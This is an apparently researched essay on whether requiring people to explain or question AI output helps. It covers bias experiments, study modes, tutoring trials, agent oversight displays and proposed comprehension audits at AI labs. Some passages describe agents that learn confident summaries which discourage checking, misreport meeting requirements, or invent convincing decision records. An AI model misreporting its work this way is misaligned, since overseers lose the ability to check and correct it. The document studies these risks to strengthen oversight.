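The usual remedy is to make people consider the other side. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested this with people judging new evidence on social issues. One instruction was to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Another was to ask themselves whether they would have rated a study the same way if its results had supported the other side. The second instruction reduced bias more, plausibly because it gave people a specific question to ask, whereas most people already believe they are being fair.

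Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) found that a similar technique works with numbers. A suggested figure tends to pull people's own estimates towards it, but it had less influence on experts who first listed arguments against it. An accountant who receives a revenue forecast from an AI could likewise list reasons why the figure might be too high or too low.

Considering the literal opposite of a diagnosis isn't much use, because "not pneumonia" doesn't explain the patient's symptoms. Hirt and Markman's experiments suggest that people can consider any plausible alternative instead. Participants explained either one or two possible outcomes of an event and then judged how likely each outcome was. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias even when it wasn't the opposite of the first, apparently because it led people to think of further possibilities.

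The effect depended on whether people found the alternative plausible. If the only alternative to pneumonia a doctor can think of is a rare tropical disease, the doctor may dismiss it and feel reassured that the diagnosis is pneumonia.

### Discovering a gap in one's understanding

Explaining how something works can also reduce confidence. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) proposed that people have an "illusion of explanatory depth", meaning they think they understand how things work better than they do. People who have to explain step by step how an everyday device such as a zip works often get stuck and then rate their understanding lower. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) re-examined the claim in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*.

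This fits with the textbook research on self-explanation. The apparent conflict with Koehler's review comes from a difference between two kinds of explanation. The doctor can explain why pneumonia is likely by listing the signs that fit it. Explaining how pneumonia caused each of the patient's symptoms is harder, because the doctor also has to account for the calf symptom.

However, recognising a gap in their knowledge doesn't necessarily help users catch an AI error. The doctor could look for another diagnosis, but could also conclude that the AI is more likely to be right. Or the doctor could ask the AI to fill the gap. It might reply that the calf is swollen because of the flight, which sounds reasonable but doesn't correct the mistake.

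### How this might apply to AI advice

No published experiment appears to have required users to explain why an AI's answer was right and then measured how often they accepted wrong answers. The risk that requiring such explanations will make users accept more wrong answers is therefore inferred from experiments on people's judgements about patients' futures, firefighters and jam.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations provided by the AI made people rely more on its answers, including the wrong ones, although inconsistencies in an explanation could reduce overreliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. So reading arguments for an answer doesn't reliably help people spot that it is wrong. People who write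 the arguments themselves might do better, because they have to think them through, or worse, because they may become more attached to arguments they produced.

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) has more encouraging results. Participants stated their own views and then discussed their disagreements with an AI. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who received ordinary AI explanations, without rejecting more of the right ones. The comparison group had also formed a view before seeing the AI's advice, so that step alone can't explain the difference. But because participants discussed their reasons with the AI, the result doesn't show what people would gain from only writing them down.

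An assistant can also give reasons to doubt its own answer, which *Adjust for Trust* (2025) explores as a way to reduce overreliance. Reading these reasons is less work for users than thinking of their own. As with AI-written questions, however, the AI may miss its own mistake.

Tao and colleagues' experiment is still the best evidence against the worry that giving reasons backfires. Students who gave reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions, although some echoed the AI's rationale. But the question let them argue for either accepting or rejecting a suggestion, and nobody knows whether they would still benefit if they had to say why each suggestion was an improvement.

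### Wording the question

Asking users to explain why an answer is right is a different intervention from asking what would make it wrong, and designers shouldn't assume that evidence for one supports the other. The doctor can answer the first question by listing symptoms already on the screen. Answering the second requires naming something that would count against pneumonia, such as a swollen calf or a scan showing a clot, which the doctor can then check for.

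Small changes in the wording of a question could matter. Asking users "Why is this wrong?" implies that there is a mistake, so if Koehler is right, answering should make them more confident that there is one, even when the AI is correct. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, this could cause more errors than it prevents. The research on considering the opposite offers little guidance on this risk because it mostly measured whether people became less biased, not whether they could tell right answers from wrong ones.

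Questions about failure also need to focus on how the user would detect it, which Ghosh and colleagues' what-if question does not. If the tool asked, "What would happen if the diagnosis were wrong?", the doctor could write that the patient would get the right treatment late, without considering how to detect the error.

Asking people to explain why an answer is right can still help them learn, provided that someone has checked the answer first. A training tool could prompt the doctor to say what would rule out pneumonia and, once the scan has shown a clot, to explain how the clot produced each symptom. If explaining the diagnosis then makes the doctor more confident in it, the diagnosis will be correct.

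## Time cost and voluntary use

Even a well-worded question takes time to answer, and users spend most of that time on suggestions that were fine anyway. The value of requiring reasons therefore depends partly on how long people spend writing them for each error they avoid. Tao and colleagues' writing exercise gives enough data for a rough estimate.

### The time it takes to avoid one error

Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time for deciding on all eight suggestions was 120.5 seconds without reasons and 296.6 seconds with them. Giving reasons therefore added about 176 seconds, or 22 seconds per suggestion. Each student saw four flawed suggestions, and students who gave reasons accepted 24 percentage points fewer of these. On average, then, a student avoided 4 × 0.24 = 0.96 flawed suggestions, and the time per error avoided was

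176 seconds ÷ 0.96 ≈ 183 seconds, or about three minutes.

This calculation combines two slightly different groups, because the times exclude students who accepted everything and the 24-point fall includes them. Excluding them from both makes the fall about 19 points and the result nearly four minutes. The difference between two medians may understate the average extra time, since a few students could have written for much longer. The estimate also leaves out the time a teacher or manager would need to read the reasons.

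Half the suggestions were flawed by design. For other error rates, the formula is

extra time per error avoided = 22 seconds ÷ (0.24 × share of suggestions that are flawed).

| Share of suggestions that are flawed | Reasons written per error avoided | Extra time per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 8 | 3 minutes |
| 1 in 5 | 21 | 8 minutes |
| 1 in 20 | 83 | 31 minutes |
| 1 in 100 | 417 | 2.5 hours |

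It is well worth spending half an hour to keep an invented reference out of a grant application, but that is far too long to spend avoiding a clumsy heading.

### When errors are rare

The figures in the table are based on each reason still taking 22 seconds and still reducing acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 points when flaws are rare. Both assumptions are doubtful. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-rayed bags, research has generally found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. The doctors in Riyadh may have had a similar problem when they wrongly overrode allergy alerts. If giving a reason reduced acceptance by only 12 points when one suggestion in 20 was flawed, users would spend about an hour giving reasons for each error avoided.

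The effect could also grow. People who seldom see a bad suggestion may accept nearly every bad one when they don't have to give reasons, which leaves more errors for the requirement to prevent. In Skitka's flight simulation, students followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions. But every student with an aid had the same one, so the experiment didn't test whether students would catch more errors if the aid failed more often.

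People might also get faster with practice, but this would only count as saving time if they still thought about each suggestion. Someone who pastes "improves clarity" 83 times spends very little time and probably avoids no errors.

### Asking about fewer decisions

If the other figures stay the same, halving an assistant's error rate doubles the time users spend per error avoided. A rule that requires a reason for every suggestion therefore becomes harder to defend as AI improves, and it becomes more important to choose which suggestions need one.

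Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions for a report, and five are flawed. Four of the five flaws are in the 20 suggestions that add a fact, figure or source. Writing a reason for all 100 would take the user about 37 extra minutes and avoid 1.2 errors on average. Writing reasons for only those 20 would take about seven minutes and avoid almost one error, which is four-fifths of the benefit in a fifth of the time.

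The cost of a mistake matters as well as its likelihood. Asking for a reason saves time overall if

chance of a flaw × 0.24 × time lost to an accepted flaw > 22 seconds.

If one suggestion in 100 is flawed, asking the user about each one saves time overall only if accepting a flawed one would waste more than two and a half hours. Asking about a comma would not save time, but asking about a change that could ruin a week's work easily would.

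A tool could also question users when the AI has low confidence in its answer. This would miss the errors that the AI makes with high confidence, and users might assume that a suggestion is safe if no question appears. Adding a few questions about randomly chosen suggestions would make users less likely to assume this.

Programming teams have a particular reason to be selective, because checking AI output already takes them a lot of time. *Vibe Coding* cites data from software teams whose code review time rose by 441%.

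### Learning from correct answers

These calculations leave out learning, which doesn't depend on the AI being wrong. A programmer can learn from explaining code that works perfectly.

Sankaranarayanan's experiment allows a similar estimate for learning. The group with the explanation gate took 16.4 minutes longer to build their page, and the share who could then fix the bug without AI was 38.5 percentage points higher. That is about 43 minutes of extra building time for each additional person who could fix it. This figure doesn't depend on the assistant making mistakes, but it's probably too low because the gate's questions repeatedly covered the part of the code that contained the bug.

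The two aims also call for questions about different things. Questions meant to catch errors should cover work where the AI is likely to make a serious mistake. Questions meant to help someone learn should cover what the person will need to know but doesn't yet understand, which may include routine code that the AI always gets right. These questions should stop once the person understands the material.

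### Learning modes in commercial assistants

Large AI companies mostly let users decide whether to answer questions while they work. ChatGPT's study mode can ask what a student already knows, where they got stuck or what step they would try next. OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT* explains that users can normally leave study mode by deleting the word "Study" from the message box. ChatGPT may also give a direct answer while study mode is on.

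BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating* reported that parents couldn't lock students into study mode when it launched in July 2025. Some schools and universities can now require it on the accounts they manage, where students can't turn it off. Parents can set "Study hours" during which new chats start in study mode, but a teenager can still switch it off in each chat.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. In microeconomics, students with access to ChatGPT's study mode scored about 15% higher than the control group (equivalent to 69 instead of 60). In neuroscience there was no clear difference, though technical problems reduced some students' study time. Because the control group used Google Search and YouTube without AI, the trial can't show whether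 study mode's questions help. Ordinary ChatGPT might have produced the same gain.

Anthropic's *Output styles* describes two relevant settings in its coding tool, Claude Code. In the Explanatory style, Claude adds short notes on why it made particular choices, and the user doesn't have to do anything. In the Learning style, Claude also leaves a few lines for the user to write where there is a real design decision, such as how to handle errors, and then waits. Neither style requires the user to explain anything in words. The user can switch to another style with a single command, and Anthropic notes that a style is only an instruction to the model, so "nothing enforces it".

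Google's equivalent, Guided Learning in Gemini, also leads students through problems with questions. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google, 2026) reports a trial with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half the classes used Guided Learning in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks, with pupils working in pairs. These classes improved by 0.258 standard deviations more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488), enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

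In that trial, 69% of pupils reached the 12 hours of use that Google had requested. Google had expected much less, because voluntary use of new educational tools often stays around 5%. But teachers planned the lessons, set the opening questions and led a class discussion afterwards, so the pupils weren't choosing a mode for themselves. The other classes had standard lessons, so the gain reflects the tool and the teaching together. Pupils who started out better at maths also gained more, which is a concern if such tools are meant to help those who are behind.

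### An optional tutor in 18 schools

The best evidence on students' voluntary use of an AI tutor comes from a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, reported in *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026). The trial took place during daily remedial maths sessions. In randomly chosen year groups, students practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, and could open its AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Khanmigo gave hints and asked questions but did not give answers. Other year groups had their usual remedial lessons, often with different practice software.

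In the second year, Oreopoulos and Low could match 563 students' messages to their exercises. Of these students, 96% messaged Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of the days they practised. The median student messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, which is when a tutor should be most useful.

| Type of message | Share of messages |
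|---|---|
| Bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Maths question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| Low effort, such as "idk" or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Unrelated to the task | 9.3% |

Fewer than one message in ten in these conversations was off-task, although Kentz (2026), in *Want Students to Think With AI?*, writes that the conversations were rarely about maths. Students rarely asked a maths question or explained a step. Their bare answers are hard to interpret, because a student who types "48" may be making no effort or may be giving the short reply that Khanmigo's question called for.

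Students in the programme gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year in maths. Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, prefers 0.14, the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year. (Khan runs Khan Academy, which didn't design or run the trial.) Both figures cover the whole programme, so neither isolates the tutor's effect. The gain per hour of practice was about 0.007 standard deviations. That is within the range that a separate study, co-written by Oreopoulos, estimated for Khan Academy without AI, so practice alone could explain the gain.

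In January 2026, Khan Academy made its AI tutor, Khanmigo, open automatically when a student loaded an exercise. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged it, including after mistakes. Opening the chat automatically saves students one click, but they still have to think of something to write.

### Would requiring it help?

The trial shows that an optional feature can have little effect because people rarely use it. If students use a tutor after about one mistake in six, and each use helps equally, they get about a sixth of the benefit of using it after every mistake. An optional explanation feature is likely to lose a similar share of its benefit, especially among people who struggle with the work and would have to admit that they are confused.

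A requirement might not recover the other five-sixths. Oreopoulos and Low didn't compare optional with compulsory use, and students who chatted more didn't clearly learn more once the researchers accounted for how many skills each student had mastered. Students may also have ignored the tutor when it could help least, such as after a careless slip. They could also meet a requirement to reply by typing "idk".

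In a related trial in the same district, a rule made students practise more but did not improve their test results. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, randomly assigned more than 6,000 students to different versions of a maths practice platform. Some could move on fairly freely, while others first had to get three questions in a row right. Among students without AI, those under the rule completed 4.6 more questions in the first exercise, and the share who got three in a row right rose by 29 percentage points, but they did no better on a test a week later.

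Some students also had an AI tutor that guided them through their mistakes. Among students under the rule, those with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on a delayed test question about the first exercise, though the difference was only marginally significant. The rule may have given students a reason to use a helpful tutor. But it required correct answers, not explanations or conversations with the tutor, so the trial is only indirect evidence about requiring explanations.

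Adult involvement can increase use, but not reliably. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal (2026) report in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* that supervised sessions in India raised weekly use of Khan Academy from 7 to 47 minutes, and maths scores by almost half a standard deviation. But in a trial described in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), students barely used an AI tutoring platform, and adding a human tutor didn't make them more likely to log on.

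Kentz makes the most direct case for compulsion. If a school wants AI to support students' thinking, Kentz argues, using it can't be voluntary, because students will otherwise go to "the chatbot in the next tab". But Kentz concedes that requiring students to participate doesn't necessarily get them to make an effort, and recommends grading the conversations. In a pilot, 21 students in Switzerland submitted complete transcripts for marking, and 18 of them said afterwards that their approach to AI had changed. This is weak evidence, because there was no control group and most of the data came from the students themselves. Grading transcripts also takes time, as Elkhodr and Gide found when they checked theirs.

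### The case for user choice

A software company rarely knows why someone is asking for help. A shopkeeper who needs one spreadsheet formula a year may reasonably want to paste it in without learning how it works, and an expert may already understand the answer better than any explanation they wrote would show. A compulsory question takes time from both and teaches them little. People who choose to answer questions probably also put more effort into their answers than people who must answer to continue.

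These requirements are also hard to enforce when other tools are easy to reach. A school can require study mode on its own accounts, but a student with a phone can ask another chatbot. The student then misses the guiding questions, and the school has no record of what the student asked. Companies face the same problem because people tend to dislike designs that force them to think and can switch to a less demanding product.

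The argument for choice is weaker when people misjudge what helps them. In the trial by Kreijkes and colleagues, more pupils preferred using the chatbot than preferred taking notes, although they learned more from taking notes. A school can still let students decide how to prepare and then give them an unaided test, which rewards explanation if it helps them learn but doesn't require it. However, students who prepare badly would find out too late unless the school tests them early and often.

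Voluntary explanation is hardest to defend when a user's mistake harms someone else. A developer who skips the explanation saves a few minutes, but if the code charges customers twice, they lose money. An employer has good reason to require an explanation in that case, but the time estimates suggest limiting the requirement to changes that could do serious harm.

A middle way is to let people choose in advance. Oreopoulos and Low suggest that students avoided Khanmigo partly because of present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate effort. If using the tutor is always optional, students have to overcome this bias after every mistake. Claude Code saves a user's choice of the Learning style for the whole project, so they only have to decide once, but they can undo the choice as soon as the work gets tedious. A tool could instead let users commit to answering questions until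 the end of a session. They could refuse at the start, when refusing saves them nothing immediately, but not later, when they most want to skip a question.

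## Human understanding as a condition for approving the work of AI agents

Requiring users to answer a question about every suggestion works only if they can read every suggestion, which is difficult with AI agents. An agent carries out a task in many steps by itself, for example by editing dozens of files, running the program and fixing whatever breaks. Agents often ask a person to approve steps along the way, but the person can click "approve" without knowing what the agent has done. Some researchers therefore want people to show that they understand an agent's work before their company can release it or build on it.

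### Approval without understanding

In *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, Lumbroso (2026) distinguishes two uses of language when people delegate work. Cybernetic language, such as "pass the salt", is meant to get something done and succeeds if the action follows. Epistemic language is meant to convey understanding and succeeds if it is accurate and the listener can check it. Lumbroso worries about messages that sound like explanations but serve only to win approval.

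Suppose an agent has changed a shop's payment code and writes, "I added automatic retries to make payments more reliable." The owner will probably approve this, but the agent could have written the same sentence about a change that charges customers twice. If the agent adds "because the bank ignores duplicate requests", the owner can ask the bank whether that is true. Lumbroso does not object to a one-word approval from a person who has read the reasons, but sees a danger in approving work whose reasons nobody could recover.

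Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce actions and notes faster than people can review them, and that constant requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue". They also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, agents may learn to write confident summaries that discourage checking.

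For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they reviewed the results, some treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One called their understanding of agent-written code "very surface level" and had struggled to change something as small as a font size. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, so the sample may not represent developers today.

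One developer read every line of code for serious projects. In meetings, colleagues made decisions that depended on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Expecting to explain the code seems to have given the developer a good reason to read it.

### Clearer displays of an agent's work

A better display might help if people miss errors because there is too much to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, searches the web and shows its plan, actions and screenshots.

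In one task, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three people noticed.

The next study compared different summaries of an agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also varied between summaries, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, but a sensible plan can still include a badly executed step.

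In the last study, the researchers added links to the evidence for each item on the list. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
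| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average confidence (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of wrong answers with both displays, so the new one did not reduce overreliance. They were somewhat faster with it and more confident, including when they were wrong. The study is so small that most of these differences could be due to chance, and even the rise in confidence about wrong answers is of borderline statistical significance. That rise is plausible, though, because the display relied on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, people saw a green tick.

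In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) measured users' understanding as well as results. Their agent, PISTA, pauses after each important step, shows the formula it used and lets the user question or change it. Sixteen people did one task with PISTA and another with an ordinary agent that made all its changes at once. After each task, they had to explain aloud what the agent had done and why.

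The researchers counted the points people made in each explanation, such as a step, a formula, a mistake or the reason for a change. People made an average of 4.38 points after using PISTA and 2.94 after using the ordinary agent (p = 0.015). They completed about the same share of the work correctly, 53% with PISTA and 50% with the ordinary agent. So PISTA may have improved understanding without clearly improving the spreadsheets.

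People could score well on the measure by repeating what they had just read, because PISTA shows an explanation of every step. One participant also trusted PISTA enough that they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Because everyone explained the work after both tasks, the study doesn't show what requiring an explanation would achieve.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest interrupting people at high-stakes moments with questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Ghosh and colleagues tested a similar question about assumptions on AI plans, with unclear results. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them, which a spoken explanation can't show.

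### Recording what would have changed the decision

Lumbroso wants agents to record every important choice and the condition that would have reversed it. The record has five parts, shown here for the payment example.

| Part | What the agent might write |
|---|---|
| Options | Retry failed payments automatically, or ask the customer to try again |
| Recommendation | Retry automatically |
| Rationale | Most failures are brief connection faults, and the bank ignores duplicate requests |
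| Confidence | Medium, because nobody has tested a retry after a long delay |
| Falsifier | If the bank ever charges for a duplicate, ask the customer instead |

The owner can't read the code but can ask the bank about duplicates. A bad falsifier would be "if this is wrong, we'll spend a week on refunds", which describes the consequence of a mistake but gives no way to detect one. This is apparently an easy mistake to make. When Lumbroso audited ten falsifiers from real projects that used the format, all ten described a consequence.

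An agent could also invent a convincing record, so Lumbroso proposes a test. Someone who has seen only the record predicts how the agent's choice would change in a new situation, such as the bank starting to charge for duplicates. The same model then repeats the task from the original instructions, once unchanged and once with the new situation. If the person predicts a switch but the model still chooses automatic retries, the mismatch needs investigating. The test should also include an irrelevant change, such as a new logo, which ought to make no difference. Lumbroso hasn't run this test yet, and passing it would show only that the model's choices can be predicted from the record, so the bank might still charge twice.

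Lumbroso uses Virginia's sentencing rules to show what happens without such records. The state introduced a risk score that recommended alternatives to prison for some offenders, and widened the guideline range so that judges could follow or ignore the recommendation without giving a reason. Stevenson and Doleac found that Black defendants received sentences 12% to 24% longer than white defendants with the same risk score. Researchers could see the pattern across thousands of cases, but no one could look up why a judge had ignored the recommendation in a particular case. Lumbroso accepts that this doesn't show written reasons would have narrowed the gap.

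In Lumbroso's scheme, the agent does the explaining, so it isn't forced explanation, and a person could still approve the record without reading it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a form on which the decision-maker records how well they understand each part of a safety argument and whether the decision depends on it. In one completed example, the decision depended on a claim about how well the safety controls worked, but the decision-maker understood only the claim's role in the argument. Under the form, the decision-maker then has three choices: close the gap, rely on someone with good grounds for the claim, or not decide.

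Asking people what they don't understand is a useful change from asking them to defend a choice. But people often don't know what they don't understand until they try to explain it.

### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that people who delegate work to AI need to keep a minimum level of understanding, which they call the Cognitive Integrity Threshold. Below it, people can no longer meaningfully oversee the AI. They also describe a "Capability-Comprehension Gap", in which people's results improve with AI while their own understanding of the work gets worse. They propose regularly testing people's understanding without AI to check that they stay above the threshold.

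Requiring people to understand an AI agent's work before they approve it is sensible, but a company would still have to decide what to ask them, how much understanding is enough and what happens to people who don't meet the standard. The right level of understanding depends on the stakes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight that work needs and the oversight it gets. By that definition, a rough understanding may be enough for a prototype but far too little for a system that trains other AI models.

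Bodkin and colleagues analysed pull requests in 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations to look for signs that human attention is declining. In early 2024, before coding agents were common, people wrote 3.96 comments per thousand lines of code they reviewed. By June 2026, the rate was 1.82 for changes with no detectable AI involvement and 1.44 for changes with detectable AI involvement.

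Most of this decline comes from changes getting longer, so it overstates any loss of attention. The published totals imply that the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600 without detectable AI and 770 with it. Comments per reviewed change fell by roughly a quarter in both groups, from about 1.45 to 1.1. That is still worrying, since one might expect a longer change to attract more comments.

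The share of changes that received any human review fell less. It stayed near 80% for changes without detectable AI, and was 71% in June 2026 for changes with it. The share was lowest for accounts that had at least 300 changes merged in a single quarter, where it fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026.

A reviewer can understand a change perfectly and have nothing to add, so comments are an imperfect measure of understanding, and finding out what people understand requires asking them. Public projects may also differ from the private work of AI companies.

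### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues designed comprehension audits for the companies building the most advanced AI, where AI already does much of the research. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task from a broad request while a person supervised and approved the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person could supervise and approve the result without understanding the work.

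The auditors ideally come from outside the company but work inside it for months, with access to its code and plans. They audit "contributions", such as completed experiments or changes to how the company trains a model. A contribution may include hundreds of code changes. The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because the work is important or shows warning signs, such as a jump in the amount of code. They study each contribution without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice.

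At the meeting, which might last up to 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They can use AI to find and display files but not to analyse anything or produce answers. They must also say if they learned something only after finishing the work, since the audit concerns what they understood when they approved it. Nobody has to know everything, but someone on the team must be able to answer each important question.

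| Required understanding | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Deep | The system's design, how its code behaves, and how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside an AI model and the root causes of its behaviour |

The "limited" tier exists because no one fully understands how modern AI models work. Teams don't have to understand these models better than the rest of the industry does.

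The auditors then give one of three grades. A team passes if it shows acceptable understanding of everything the auditors examined. It gets a conditional pass, with a deadline for improvement, if it has a gap that concerns a less important part or arose because a colleague left. It fails if it has even one serious gap in an important part.

A team that fails must stop developing the affected work, and the company must pause any release that depends on it, including internal releases. The pause ends when the team shows the auditors that it has closed the gap. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses the authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw the affected releases. Putting off the meeting for too long leads to the same pause.

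A team can appeal to a review board, but the pause continues during the appeal. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that the team doesn't benefit from extra study time. Individuals aren't supposed to face discipline or a worse performance review because of a failing result.

A comprehension audit is therefore an explanation gate with human judges. Unlike VibeCheck and the merge quizzes, it covers only a sample of the work. It can examine people's understanding in much more depth, but it usually takes place after the team has approved the work, and perhaps after others have started using it.

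### A fictional audit

Bodkin and colleagues give two invented examples, which they drafted with AI. In one, a team of five has built a program that trains many versions of a model, scores them and automatically sends the best one to other teams. AI agents wrote about 70% of the code. The code passed all its tests, and a person reviewed every change.

The team leader describes the system well and gives good reasons for combining accuracy, test results and safety into a single score. An auditor then asks what happens if a training run stops early, and the leader answers that the program excludes that run. When the auditor asks to see where, a colleague opens the code and finds that the program instead fills in the missing results with the median of the completed runs.

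For example, suppose the overall score is the average of the three measures, and a run scores 96 for accuracy but crashes before the other two tests. If the median for each of those tests is 84, the program gives the run an overall score of (96 + 84 + 84) ÷ 3 = 88. The best completed run scored 86, so the program sends other teams a model that was never tested for safety.

Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has already happened. The team passes the part on design but fails the part on how the code behaves, so it fails overall. It has to find out whether any unfinished run was sent on, correct the program and show that it now understands the code.

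A fixed question might have missed the gap, because the leader's first answers were good. The auditor found it by asking a follow-up question and then comparing the answer with the code.

In the other example, a test score moves by six points for no clear reason. An engineer runs the test again, gets a normal result and reports that one. The engineer can list the likely causes but, when the auditor presses, can't justify ignoring the first result. The team still passes, with advice to be more careful, because the engineer understands the problem. Comprehension audits would therefore let some bad work through, because people can understand what they approve and still be wrong to approve it.

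### Could it work?

Teams might rehearse for audits. Bodkin and colleagues reply that short notice leaves little time for this, and that auditors can ask follow-up questions and look for notes showing what people knew earlier. These checks should catch memorised answers, but may not catch a clever engineer who studies the code all night. Protecting individuals from punishment reduces the incentive to cheat, but failing could delay a major launch, so the team would still badly want to pass. However, the audits are partly meant to get people to study agents' code in case they are audited. Bodkin and colleagues hope for this effect, citing Mosier and colleagues' finding that people who felt accountable checked automation more.

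The audits also need auditors who know as much as the people they question, and few such auditors exist. A company that pays the auditors or controls their access could pressure them to pass its teams. Bodkin and colleagues would prefer a law that requires outside audits and doesn't let the company choose the auditor. They admit that the independence of existing auditing organisations is in doubt, because AI companies mostly take part voluntarily.

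Sampling works well for detecting a widespread loss of understanding. If a share *f* of contributions would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the contributions would fail, auditing 17 gives a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If one in 20 would fail, the chance is only 58%, and reaching 99% takes 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognised half, the chances with 17 audits would drop from 99% to 90% and from 58% to 35%.

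A random sample is unlikely to include any one dangerous piece of work. If a company produced 1,000 contributions in three months, 17 random audits would have less than a 2% chance of including a given one, so auditors would also choose work that looks risky. A team could hide a project from the auditors, though Bodkin and colleagues argue that this would be hard for large projects because companies track who uses their computing power.

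The meetings wouldn't slow a company down much. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting initial training and setting up access. Understanding the agents' work well enough to pass would take people more time than the meetings. If a person needs a day to understand what an agent does in an hour, the company's progress is limited by how fast its people can learn.

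Competitors that skip the audits could move faster. Bodkin and colleagues reply that a company that loses track of its own systems also hurts its business, and that rules binding every company would be the strongest solution. They note that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, but neither promise includes testing what staff understand.

The hardest case is work that no human can follow. Under these rules, a system whose design nobody can explain would not be approved, even if it performed perfectly. Some researchers would let other AI systems check such a system instead of humans. Bodkin and colleagues reject this until someone makes a strong, evidence-based case that AI review is safe enough. Their position is coherent, but it means giving up any benefits these unexplained systems could offer in the meantime.

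The "limited" tier also leaves a large gap. A team might understand every line of the code that trained a model but not why the model deceives its users. The team could still pass, because nobody else in the industry would know why either.

No company has tried comprehension audits. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a pilot in which every team passed would be hard to interpret, because the staff might understand their work or the auditors might be bad at finding gaps. To help distinguish these possibilities, auditors could also question some people about work they had no part in, without knowing which people these were. If those people passed as often as the real team, the audit would be a poor test of understanding.

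### What EU law asks of human overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, watch for problems and interpret its output correctly. These people must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the output, and stop the system.

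These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. An agent that writes research code inside an AI company generally wouldn't count as high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't serve the purpose that Bodkin and colleagues have in mind.

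Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand the system, but doesn't require anyone to test whether they do. Bodkin and colleagues also note that the article is vague about how well overseers must understand it. Another article requires employers and other users of these systems to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority. That makes understanding more likely, but a trained person can still approve decisions without reading them.

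Article 14 also does not require overseers to record why they accepted or rejected an output. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but they do not have to write down their reasons. The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, which can help someone reconstruct what happened but do not show the overseer's reasoning.

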